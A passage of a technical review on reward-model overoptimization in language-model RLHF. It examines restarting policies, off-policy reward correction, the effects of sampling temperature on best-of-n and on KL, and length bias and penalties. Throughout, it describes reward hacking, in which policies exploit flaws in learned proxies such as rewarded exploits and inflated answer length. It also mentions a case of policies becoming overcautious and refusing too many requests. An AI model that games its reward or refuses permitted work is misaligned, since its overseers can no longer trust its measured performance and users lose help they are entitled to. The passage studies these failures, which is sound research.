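Rombach and colleagues conclude that SFT is indispensable for Llama in their set-up, but the table supports a weaker claim. The two equal-weight rewards are mathematically identical, yet without SFT they led to rule scores of 0.664 and 0.839, and to 88 and 39 valid diagrams. Variation between runs could therefore explain much of SFT's apparent effect. When the reward put extra weight on matching the reference, Llama did better on both measures without SFT. For Qwen 2.5 14B under equal weights, SFT made no significant difference to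 rule-following or readability and slightly worsened the match to the reference.

These two 2026 comparisons measure end results and do not trace a gold-versus-proxy curve. The process-diagram study has no separate gold judge because its evaluation uses the same scores that make up the reward.

The developer of an off-the-shelf model may already have trained it with reinforcement learning, which could interact with reward hacking or mask it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) therefore studies reward hacking only in models that its authors consider free of earlier reinforcement learning.

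### Restarting, continuing and interpolating

A common remedy for overoptimization is to stop periodically, collect preferences on the policy's latest answers and train a new proxy. The policy can then restart from the SFT checkpoint or continue from where it stopped. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared these options over four rounds. It adapted a set-up from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024), which had used a single 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

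The policy was Pythia-410M, fine-tuned for three epochs on instructions and answers from the AlpacaFarm dataset. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better answer in each pair. Wolf's team trained a new proxy of 70 or 160 million parameters on these labels, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They scored the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions. They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

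PPO began each round from one of three places. It could restart from the SFT checkpoint, continue from the last round's finished policy, or interpolate between the weights at the start and end of the last round:

new start = (1 − η) · old start + η · old finish,

where setting η to 1 is the same as continuing.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. Restarting gave the most robust results in later rounds. By the fourth, the restarted policies kept a positive gold reward even at high KL, and they did best when the proxy was trained on preferences from all rounds so far. The continued policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Interpolation improved the average from round to round, especially with the larger proxy, but seeds that had overoptimized badly did not recover,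 and the results remained worse than with restarting.

The second round is the cleanest comparison because only the starting weights differ. Every option has a first-round policy trained in the same way, so the new preference data come from the same source. From the third round on, the different policies also generate different training data for their proxies. Wolf and colleagues ran restarts with the same mixture of old and new preferences as the continued runs, and the restarts improved in every round.

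The continued policy overoptimized in the second round even though it started from the checkpoint that generated the newest preference data, so its early answers should have resembled the new proxy's training data. This suggests that drift away from that data may not be the only cause. Wolf's team attributes the failure to a loss of entropy after prolonged optimization, which limits exploration. Two answers from such a policy may also be so similar that the proxy learns little from comparing them.

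However, a restarted policy also gets less optimization. By the end of the fourth round, it has had only 6,000 steps of PPO, while a continued policy has had 24,000. Plotting the results against KL doesn't remove this difference, because KL is measured from the SFT checkpoint. A continued run therefore starts its fourth round at a high KL and has no low-KL portion to compare. The experiment shows that an overoptimized policy is hard to recover, but it doesn't show that the policy's next peak comes at a lower KL.

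Wolf and colleagues used one policy size, partly because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that policy size did not affect the curve's shape. That finding is limited support for their choice, since it came from only two policies, which were both larger than 410 million parameters and gained different amounts.

### Drift away from the SFT model

In a standard run, the SFT checkpoint provides the policy's initial weights, generates the answers the proxy is trained on, and serves as the reference point for the KL penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) changes the last two during training.

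They argue that policy drift makes the proxy wrong even with unlimited data. A proxy trained on the SFT model's answers becomes the best available fit to the gold reward on those answers. If the proxy is too simple to match the gold reward everywhere, a different proxy would fit the optimized policy's answers better. More comparisons between SFT answers don't help, because they only bring the proxy closer to the best fit for SFT answers.

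In one example, a policy chooses points on a plane and the proxy has only four hidden units. As the policy moved away from its starting region, the proxy became less accurate, and gold reward rose and then fell.

Their remedy retrains the proxy on the same comparisons but gives more weight to answers that the current policy π is likely to write. The basic weight for a pair of answers is

π(y₁)π(y₂) / ( π₀(y₁)π₀(y₂) ),

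where π₀ is the SFT model. These ratios can be enormous, so for language models they raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely then keeps about 90% of its weight, which makes the correction quite gentle.

They also measured the KL penalty from the current policy after each retraining, instead of from the SFT model. In summarization experiments with Pythia-1B and an 8-billion-parameter gold model, they tested the parts separately:

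| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without changing the proxy gained 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for the full two-stage method. Much of the benefit may therefore come from letting the policy move further from its starting point, rather than from a more accurate proxy. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but didn't match the full method. Each result comes from a single run, so the 1.1-point difference between moving the reference and the full method could be noise.

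Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with three seeds, each with its own SFT model and preference data. The SFT models' win rates averaged 17.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. After PPO, the win rates averaged 62.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The same SFT recipe can produce noticeably different starting policies, so comparisons with one run per checkpoint warrant caution. Three seeds are too few to tell whether PPO narrows the differences.

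### A sweep over SFT checkpoints

The missing experiment would be feasible at this scale. Wolf and colleagues' four-round pipeline took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 GPU, plus 18 hours for gold-model scoring, so one round should take about 13 hours. Running one round for each of five SFT lengths, with eight seeds per length, would take roughly 530 GPU-hours. For their best-of-n curves, Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.

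As in a swap of source models, each checkpoint would need both a shared proxy and one trained on its own answers, which would double the compute. KL would also need to be measured from both the checkpoint's own starting point and the pretrained model that all the checkpoints share. The first measure starts every curve at zero, which hides how far SFT has already moved each checkpoint. The curves start at different points under the second measure, so a peak that seems to come later may only reflect longer SFT.

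## Experiments that change the sampling temperature

Changing the temperature is the easiest way to change a starting policy, because it requires no new model or training. Researchers have measured its effect on accuracy when a perfect checker picks the answer, and on the stability of reinforcement learning. They have seldom studied its effect when the proxy is flawed, and nobody appears to have published overoptimization curves for one policy at several temperatures.

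### What temperature does to a pool of answers

A language model computes a score z(v), called a logit, for every candidate token v. At temperature T, it chooses v with probability

exp( z(v)/T ) / Σ exp( z(u)/T ),

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens u. This is the earlier rule of raising each probability to the power 1/T, written in terms of logits.

A made-up example shows how this changes a pool. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, each a single token:

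| Answer | Probability at T = 1 | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Excellent | 20% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Poor | 9% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Exploit | 1% | 1 | 0 |

Best-of-n then behaves very differently at different temperatures:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gold reward of one answer | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation of gold reward | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
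| Chance that two answers are the same | 83% | 54% | 35% |
| Share of exploits | 0.02% | 1% | 6% |
| Best n | 66 | 10 | 3 |
| Gold reward at the best n | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Raising the temperature moves the peak from n = 66 to n = 3, even though the average quality of a single answer hardly changes. The excellent answer is 400 times as common as the exploit at T = 0.5, 20 times as common at T = 1, and 4.5 times as common at T = 2. At lower temperatures, best-of-n is therefore more likely to draw the excellent answer before the exploit.

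This depends on the exploit being rarer than the excellent answer. If their probabilities were swapped, gold reward would fall from the second sample on at all three temperatures. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help best-of-n, because it would make the excellent answer even rarer. So a low temperature doesn't always delay the peak.

### Two places to measure KL from

Changing the sampling temperature changes a policy's output distribution even without any optimization. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and at each one the model assigns 95% probability to one option and 5% to another. Sampling at T = 0.5 instead of T = 1 gives a KL divergence of 4.0 nats from the original model. According to the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of about 150 answers gives the same divergence.

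A best-of-n curve at T = 0.5 can therefore have two horizontal axes. KL from the tempered model starts at zero and measures the effect of selection alone. KL from the temperature-1 model includes the effect of cooling, so the curve starts to the right of zero. In the four-answer example, the peaks are at these distances:

| Temperature | Best n | KL by the formula | True KL from the tempered model | True KL from the temperature-1 model |
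|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 | 3.20 | 2.55 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

According to the formula, the coolest policy peaks at seven times the KL of the hottest. When KL is measured from the temperature-1 model, the ratio is only about two. Both measurements are legitimate, but researchers who compare temperatures have to state which one they use.

In this example, cooling makes the excellent answer rarer and selection makes it more common again. These effects partly cancel out, so the final distribution is closer to the original model than to the tempered one.

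### When the best-of-n formula overstates KL

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n overestimates the KL divergence at all three temperatures because the same answer is often sampled more than once. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact.

We can see why by arranging the possible answers from lowest to highest proxy reward along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Drawing an answer is then the same as drawing a uniform random number and checking which stretch it lands in. Best-of-n takes the largest of n such numbers, whose density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence of that density from the uniform one is log n − (n − 1)/n. Converting the number back to an answer discards its position within the stretch, and discarding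 information can't increase KL divergence, so the KL divergence between the answer distributions is at most this value.

If every stretch is tiny, almost nothing is lost. If a few answers have long stretches, a lot is. Suppose a policy gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the proxy scores the rare one higher. Best-of-10 returns the rare answer 65% of the time, and its KL divergence is

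0.65 · log(0.65/0.1) + 0.35 · log(0.35/0.9) ≈ 0.89 nats,

against 1.40 by the formula. With more samples the rare answer eventually wins every time, so the true value can never pass log 10, or about 2.30. The formula has no ceiling, and at n = 1,000 it gives 5.91.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the error. The formula overstates KL by at most

2n(n − 1) · (the chance that two sampled answers are the same).

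In the example with 100 tokens, that chance is about 0.005% at T = 1 and 58% at T = 0.5. The most likely answer's share of the pool rises from 0.6% to 76%. The formula is therefore much less reliable at low temperatures, where it stretches a policy's curve to the right. Two policies that peak at the same true KL could then appear to peak at different places. Long answers sampled at temperature 1 rarely repeat, so most published best-of-n curves are probably safe from this error, at least at moderate n.

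When repeats are common, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that uses the selected answer's probability ε under the starting policy:

(1 − ε)ⁿ · [ log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ] + [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] · log( [ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ] / ε ).

The researcher computes this for each selected answer and takes the average. For the two-answer policy with n = 10, the average is 0.93, close to the true KL of 0.89. The average is conjectured never to be below the true KL. There is no proof, but the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. With a language model, the researcher can compute ε exactly, as long as they use the same temperature as for sampling.

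### Best-of-n with a perfect checker

The largest temperature sweep has no proxy error. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studies pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz tested four models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on coding, mathematics and questions about what story characters believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

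The model's success rate on a question nearly always had a single peak as temperature rose. At temperature zero the model always gives the same answer, so its success rate is either 0 or 1. Raising the temperature can only lower the rate if that answer is right, but if it is wrong, some randomness raises the rate until the answers turn into nonsense.

The best temperature also depended on K. A made-up pair of questions shows how that can happen:

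| | T = 0.3 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on an easy question | 90% | 50% |
| Success rate on a hard question | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average pass@1 | 45% | 26% |
| Average pass@50 | 52% | 82% |

With one sample, the easy question determines the result, and the low temperature does better. With 50 samples, the model solves the easy question at either temperature, so the result depends only on the hard one. Orly and colleagues prove more generally that, with a budget of K samples, one more sample makes the most difference to questions that take about K attempts to solve. Much easier or much harder questions barely affect the choice of temperature.

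They also compared a single temperature with the best possible mixture of temperatures. The mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but tuning one temperature to K recovered most of that advantage. In a simplified case with two equally hard questions, they show that splitting the samples between two specialized temperatures helps only if each temperature is more than twice as effective on its own question as a single compromise temperature would be.

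With a perfect checker, extra samples can only help, so none of these curves can turn down. The study shows how temperature affects coverage, but an overoptimization curve also depends on how often the policy writes wrong answers that the proxy overrates.

### Best-of-n with a flawed proxy

The best temperature can depend on whether answers are selected with a perfect checker or a flawed proxy. In the four-answer example, choosing among ten answers with a perfect checker would give a gold reward of 0.82 at T = 0.5, 0.96 at T = 1 and 0.98 at T = 2. Choosing with the flawed proxy gives 0.81, 0.87 and 0.53. The T = 2 policy has the highest reward with the perfect checker but the lowest with the proxy because of an exploit that makes up only 6% of its answers.

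Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) show in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* how much accuracy best-of-n sampling can lose when the verifier is flawed. With 32 answers per problem on the MATH test, Gemma 2B wrote at least one correct answer for 60.0% of problems, but best-of-32 returned a correct one for only 26.8%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model with best-of-n selection built into the training objective, which taught it to mix its best answers with more varied ones. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose 7 points to 67.0%, but best-of-32 accuracy rose only 4 points to 30.8%.

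Chow and colleagues also looked for the best combination of temperature and n on each MATH problem. Easier problems did best with a low temperature and often with few samples, while harder ones needed a higher temperature and more samples. This agrees with the results under a perfect checker, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about overoptimization. A small best n could mean that extra samples led the verifier to choose a wrong answer, or that the model got the problem right every time and extra samples made no difference. Chance also affects which setting comes out best on a single problem.

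In the multiple-choice experiment from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues controlled the proxy's errors directly. Their policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y)^α · exp( β·r(y) ),

where p is the starting policy and r is the proxy reward. The exponent α acts as an inverse temperature on whole answers, and β sets how strongly the policy follows the proxy. With α = 1, this is ordinary KL-regularized optimization. For other values of α, it is the same optimization with KL measured from the tempered model instead of the original one.

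The task was ScienceQA, a set of science questions with images and two to five options. The policy, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was restricted to answering with a single letter, so the researchers could compute every probability exactly. They built an artificial proxy that rewarded a wrong option at a chosen error rate. They then fitted α and β on 200 questions and tested the result on 4,041 others.

Sampling from LLaVA without the proxy gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most likely letter gave 66.1%. With a very accurate proxy, the best α was close to zero, so the policy mostly ignored LLaVA's own probabilities. The best α was larger with a mediocre proxy. When α was fixed at 1 and β couldn't be negative, the best β fell to zero once the proxy's accuracy was 40% or lower, roughly the level of guessing. Below that level, a negative β worked better, because the proxy's choice was then evidence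 that an option was wrong. Two other vision-language models gave similar results.

These results suggest that the right temperature depends on how reliable the proxy is. They don't show where accuracy peaks at each temperature, because the researchers report the best pair of weights rather than accuracy as β rises with α held fixed. As β grows, the policy chooses whatever the proxy rewards, so accuracy approaches the proxy's own accuracy for any finite α. Temperature can change the starting accuracy and the peak, but not this limit.

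When answers are longer than one token, sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the token temperature. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. After A there are ten equally likely endings, and after B there is only one. A token temperature of 0.5 raises A's share from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and renormalizing lowers A's share from 60% to 18%, because each answer that starts with A has a probability of only 6%. The ScienceQA answers were one token long, so the two methods were identical for them.

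Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whole-answer sharpening on long mathematical solutions, with α = 4 and no proxy. Sampling exactly from p⁴ isn't feasible, so they approximated it by repeatedly rewriting parts of an answer. On MATH-500, this raised single-answer accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6, across three base models. But with eight answers per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with sharpening and 408 without it. Sharpening made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but didn't widen the range of problems it could solve. On the harder AIME competition problems, sharpening brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A cooler start can therefore make some kinds of bad answer more common, and a flawed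 proxy might reward them.

A direct test would sample one policy at several temperatures, score all the answers with the same proxy and gold judge, and plot gold reward against n. Reweighting an existing pool of answers wouldn't be enough, because the probabilities of long answers differ so widely that one or two would carry nearly all the weight. At the scale of the test by Aouad and colleagues, five temperatures would require more than five million answers. The proxy's training data would also matter, since a proxy trained on answers sampled at T = 1 may be less accurate on stranger answers sampled at T = 1.5.

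### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Much of the damage from a high temperature comes from the thousands of tokens that are individually very unlikely. Suppose one suitable token has 99.9% of the probability at each step, and 1,000 unsuitable ones share the rest equally. At T = 1, about 10% of 100-token answers contain an unsuitable token. At T = 1.5, the unsuitable tokens' combined probability rises from 0.1% to 9% at each step, and almost every answer contains one.

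Two common settings limit this. *Top-p* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and *min-p* drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With p = 0.95, top-p removes all the unsuitable tokens at T = 1. At T = 1.5, it keeps about 450 of them if the sampler applies it after the temperature, because the suitable token's probability is then below 95%. A min-p of 0.05 removes them at both temperatures.

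Truncation, like temperature, changes the starting policy. It can delay a peak by removing exploits that begin with an unlikely token, or lower the peak by removing unusual good answers. It also complicates the KL axis, because if only the starting policy is truncated, the optimized policy can produce answers that have zero probability under the starting policy, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Orly and colleagues argue that their results for temperature extend to min-p truncation, but only with a perfect checker.

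### Rollout temperature during training

In reinforcement learning, temperature decides which answers the policy gets to learn from. Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *T1*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with different rollout temperatures and top-p fixed at 0.95:

| Rollout setting | MATH-500 | AIME | Omni-MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2% | 10.3% | 28.5% |
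| T = 0.9 | 78.2% | 19.1% | 32.0% |
| T = 1.1 | 84.6% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| T = 1.2 | 86.4% | 29.3% | 38.6% |
| T = 1.3 | 84.6% | 24.3% | 36.4% |
| T = 1.2 with min-p of 0.05 | 78.8% | 11.5% | 31.6% |

Training at temperatures of 1.0 or below often collapsed within a few steps. Hou and colleagues suggest that once a policy sampled at low temperature starts to repeat itself, it rarely samples a coherent answer that could help it recover. They also found that adding min-p, which is meant to make high temperatures safer, removed most of the benefit of training, made collapse more likely and worsened repetition. One possible reason is that a policy can't learn to avoid tokens it never samples.

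Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from NVIDIA, found a similar pattern with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a comparison early in training, the run sampled at T = 0.6 earned more reward at first, but it then became unstable and the run at T = 1.2 overtook it. The higher temperature also did better in a second comparison, late in training. However, it only delayed the loss of variety in the policy's answers, which a small KL penalty did more to prevent. The researchers warn that the best temperature may differ for other models.

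In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a small Qwen2.5 model trained satisfactorily on MATH only at sampling temperatures below about 1.4. They warn that the ranking of temperatures can flip during training, so a short trial may pick the wrong one. Raising the temperature only where the model was uncertain improved average accuracy on four benchmarks to 26.7%, from 24.6% with a uniform temperature of 1.2. But the share of AIME 2025 problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 53.3% to 40.5%.

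These experiments examine whether a policy learns at all. Their main reward comes from a program that checks the answer, so there is no learned proxy whose errors the policy could exploit. In the unstable run at T = 0.6, reward and test accuracy both fell, whereas overoptimization would have raised the reward while accuracy fell.

With a learned reward model, a higher rollout temperature could plausibly make the gold reward peak earlier, because reinforcement learning can't reward an exploit until the policy samples it. Suppose an exploit depends on one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at T = 1, and each training step uses 4,096 rollouts. The policy would sample the exploit about twice per step at T = 1.2, once every two or three steps at T = 1, and once every 1,100 steps at T = 0.6. But a higher temperature also helps the policy find good answers, and a policy sampled at a low temperature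 may collapse before either effect matters. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### The temperature used for testing

Researchers also choose a temperature when they sample the answers that they score. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, show how much this can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rollouts at T = 1, using GRPO, an algorithm that, like Dr.GRPO, compares several answers to each prompt. They compared it with their own method, ERPO, which replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on changes in the probability that the model assigns to the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 varied with the test temperature:

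| Policy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.4% | 46.8% | 32.8% | 0.4% |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts per problem | 66.8% | 68.4% | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts per problem | 73.0% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 10.6% |
| ERPO, 8 rollouts per problem | 79.4% | 80.6% | 75.2% | 8.6% |

Before training, the model did best at the lowest temperature. After GRPO with eight rollouts, it did best at its training temperature, T = 1. The measured gain from the same training run was therefore 41 points at T = 1 but only 14 at T = 0.1.

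The paper's most striking result is a late fall in accuracy under GRPO. The researchers ran each evaluation twice, with the model on one GPU and then split across two:

| Training step | Training accuracy | Evaluation accuracy, one GPU | Evaluation accuracy, two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 79.0% | 72.2% | 76.6% |
| 200 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 75.8% |
| 240 | 76.7% | 58.4% | 66.2% |

Zhou and colleagues call this a classic sign of reward hacking, and it looks like the right-hand side of an overoptimization curve. But the training reward was a correctness check, and the two kinds of accuracy were measured on different problems with different sampling software. This could be overfitting under Lambert's distinction. Accuracy also differs by almost eight points between one GPU and two. The weights are the same, so that gap can't come from what the policy learned to exploit. It suggests that the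 policy had become sensitive to tiny numerical differences during sampling. The fall may also be specific to one run, since the GRPO results by temperature are all above 58.4% for temperatures up to 1.

In a longer GRPO run of 1,000 steps, accuracy at high test temperatures dropped sharply after about 400 steps, and the drop spread to lower temperatures as training continued. A researcher who tested only at a low temperature would have placed the peak later.

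## Correlational and controlled evidence on response length

Response length can affect an overoptimization curve in three ways. A proxy may reward longer answers whether or not they are better. The experimenter's cap on response length limits how much a policy can lengthen its answers. Finally, a trained policy's KL divergence adds up over tokens, so longer answers put it further to the right on a KL axis.

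### KL divergence adds up over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so log(π(y)/π₀(y)) for a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. If training shifts a policy by an average of 0.02 nats per token, its KL divergence from π₀ is 1 nat for 50-token answers and 10 nats for 500-token answers.

Suppose two policies both peak at a KL of 0.02 nats per token, one with 50-token answers and the other with 500-token answers. The second policy seems to withstand ten times as much optimization when plotted against total KL, but the two peaks coincide when plotted against KL per token. Either axis is legitimate, but converting between them requires the answer lengths. For example, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) plot an average per token in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, while the best-of-n formula gives KL for whole answers.

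Longer answers also raise KL within a single run. If answers grow from 100 to 230 tokens while the shift per token stays at 0.02 nats, KL rises from 2 to 4.6 nats.

Best-of-n avoids this problem because its KL formula depends only on n. Any movement of the peak must therefore come from the answers and their scores, which makes sampled pools a cleaner way to test whether length moves the peak.

### How much of the gain comes with longer answers

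Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the proxy reward gained in PPO came with longer answers. They trained Llama-7B policies on general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). They grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared the proxy reward before and after training within each bin. Longer answers can't explain the average gain within bins.

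| Task | Mean tokens before | Mean tokens after | Gain in proxy reward | Gain at equal length | Share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because the WebGPT answers before and after training hardly overlap in length. With a stronger KL penalty, the answers averaged 120 tokens and the figure was 15%, though of a much smaller gain. The analysis also covers only proxy reward. A longer answer may contain more useful information, so a gain that comes with length isn't necessarily false.

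Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that only looks at length,

reward = 1 − | length/L − 1 |,

where L is a target length. A panel of simulated annotators compared the resulting policies with the starting policies. The length-trained policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks, against 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the real reward models.

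The annotators may favour length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT policy averaged 141 tokens, more than the length-trained policy's 118, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers instead. When they removed the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT dropped to 53%, even though the answers grew to 167 tokens.

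Length explains less of the gain in more recent experiments, at least when a judge rather than the proxy measures it. Huang, Xia and colleagues trained two chat models with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with those of a fixed reference model. It reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be if both sides wrote answers of the same length. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were:

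| Policy | Mean length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2,218 | 15.8% | 15.5% |
| ReMax | 2,916 | 25.1% | 21.8% |
| GRPO | 3,012 | 25.6% | 22.7% |
| RLOO | 3,174 | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| REINFORCE++ | 3,252 | 26.4% | 21.4% |

REINFORCE++ wrote the longest answers and had the highest raw win rate of the four methods, but it ranked last after length control. Across both models, between 56% and 73% of the raw gain remained after length control. These results are from the end of training, so they show that length control can change a ranking but not whether it would move a peak.

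Newer reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length for models whose developers had tried to train the bias out.

### Room to grow

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) describes accuracy on reasoning problems as rising with response length up to a saturation point and then levelling off. A policy can therefore improve by lengthening its answers only if they mostly fall short of that point to begin with.

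The earlier toy model, with length in place of proxy reward, shows how this could affect a peak. Suppose answers are best at 200 tokens, the proxy always scores longer answers higher, and optimization changes only the average length. A policy with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 50 needs 2 nats to reach the best length. A policy that starts at 175 tokens with the same spread needs only 0.125 nats, after which further optimization against the same proxy makes its answers worse. With a cap of 150 tokens, the first policy would never reach the peak, and its curve would rise and then flatten.

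The Stack results are consistent with this. The starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so lengthening them could add little reward, and over half of the reward gain came from other features. Singhal and colleagues give this explanation, but add that technical questions may depend more on things other than length.

The growth can vary between runs. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model whose answers initially averaged 192 tokens under a 256-token cap, and the average rose only to 204. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. These runs differ in proxy, training recipe and starting length. To isolate the effect of starting length, a researcher could fine-tune one model on short demonstrations and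 a copy on long ones, then optimize both against the same proxy with the same generous cap.

### Penalties on length

The most direct intervention subtracts something from the proxy reward for every token. It often shortens answers, but its effect on quality varies.

Singhal and colleagues' length penalty stopped PPO from improving the reward at all on two of the three tasks. On RLCD, the penalty reduced the average length from 94 to 72 tokens, and the resulting policy won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. They compared finished policies, so their results don't show where gold reward peaked.

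Lamparth and colleagues ran a more controlled test, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and using three penalty strengths with four seeds each. They measured factual accuracy on TriviaQA and general knowledge on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean tokens | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 56% | 61% | 80% |
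| 4 | 188 | 52% | 61% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 41% | 62% | 84% |

The starting model also scored 56% on TriviaQA, so the penalty, rather than training itself, caused the drop. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models tend to score low anyway, and so pushes the policy towards overconfidence. But accuracy varied a lot across seeds, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% at the strongest penalty. The team evaluated only the final checkpoint, after 600 steps, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell steadily or peaked along the way.

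Penalizing length doesn't have to reduce quality. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the reward according to length. Training with this reward raised Qwen3-8B's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 77.2 to 92.8, while its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training. Answer length grew and then shrank during the run, whereas it grew throughout under ordinary GRPO. These two scores aren't enough to show where the benchmark score peaked.

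Two experiments did follow a judge's verdicts far enough to see a decline despite a length penalty. One, by Miao and colleagues (2025) as described by Lamparth and colleagues, used PPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate according to GPT-4 still fell late in training, and the policies became overcautious and refused too many requests. The other is the DPO experiment by Rafailov and colleagues described earlier. A length penalty might still change when the decline begins, even if it doesn't prevent it.

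### One fix, different starting policies

Correcting the same proxy for length can help one starting policy and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with a model in which each answer has three features that can stand for length, confidence and quality. The gold reward is quality alone, the proxy is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from the proxy.

Under the starting policy, the features are normally distributed with variance 1, and length and quality have correlation ρ. Ideal KL-regularized optimization with penalty weight λ shifts the average of each feature by 1/λ times the sum of its covariances with the features in the proxy. Removing length from the proxy therefore changes the final gold reward by

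−ρ/λ.

The correction helps if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, which makes ρ negative, and hurts if they tend to be better. No test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish the two cases, because the proxy and the correction give those answers the same scores in both.

Part of the harm arises because the corrected proxy moves the policy less at the same λ. At equal KL, if confidence is uncorrelated with the other two features, the correction doubles the gold gain when ρ = −0.5 and reduces it by only 6% when ρ = 0.5. Gold reward in this model rises linearly with the square root of KL, so it has no peak, and the starting policy changes the slope.

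### Proxies trained to ignore length

Another approach is to remove the preference for length from the proxy before optimization starts. In *ODIN* (2024), researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland gave a reward model two outputs whose sum had to predict human preferences. Training pushed one output to correlate with length and the other not to. They then discarded the length output and optimized against the other, the quality output.

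The correction cost little accuracy (69.2%, against 70.1% for an ordinary reward model) and almost eliminated the correlation with length. But it didn't eliminate the preference for longer answers:

| | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN*'s quality output |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

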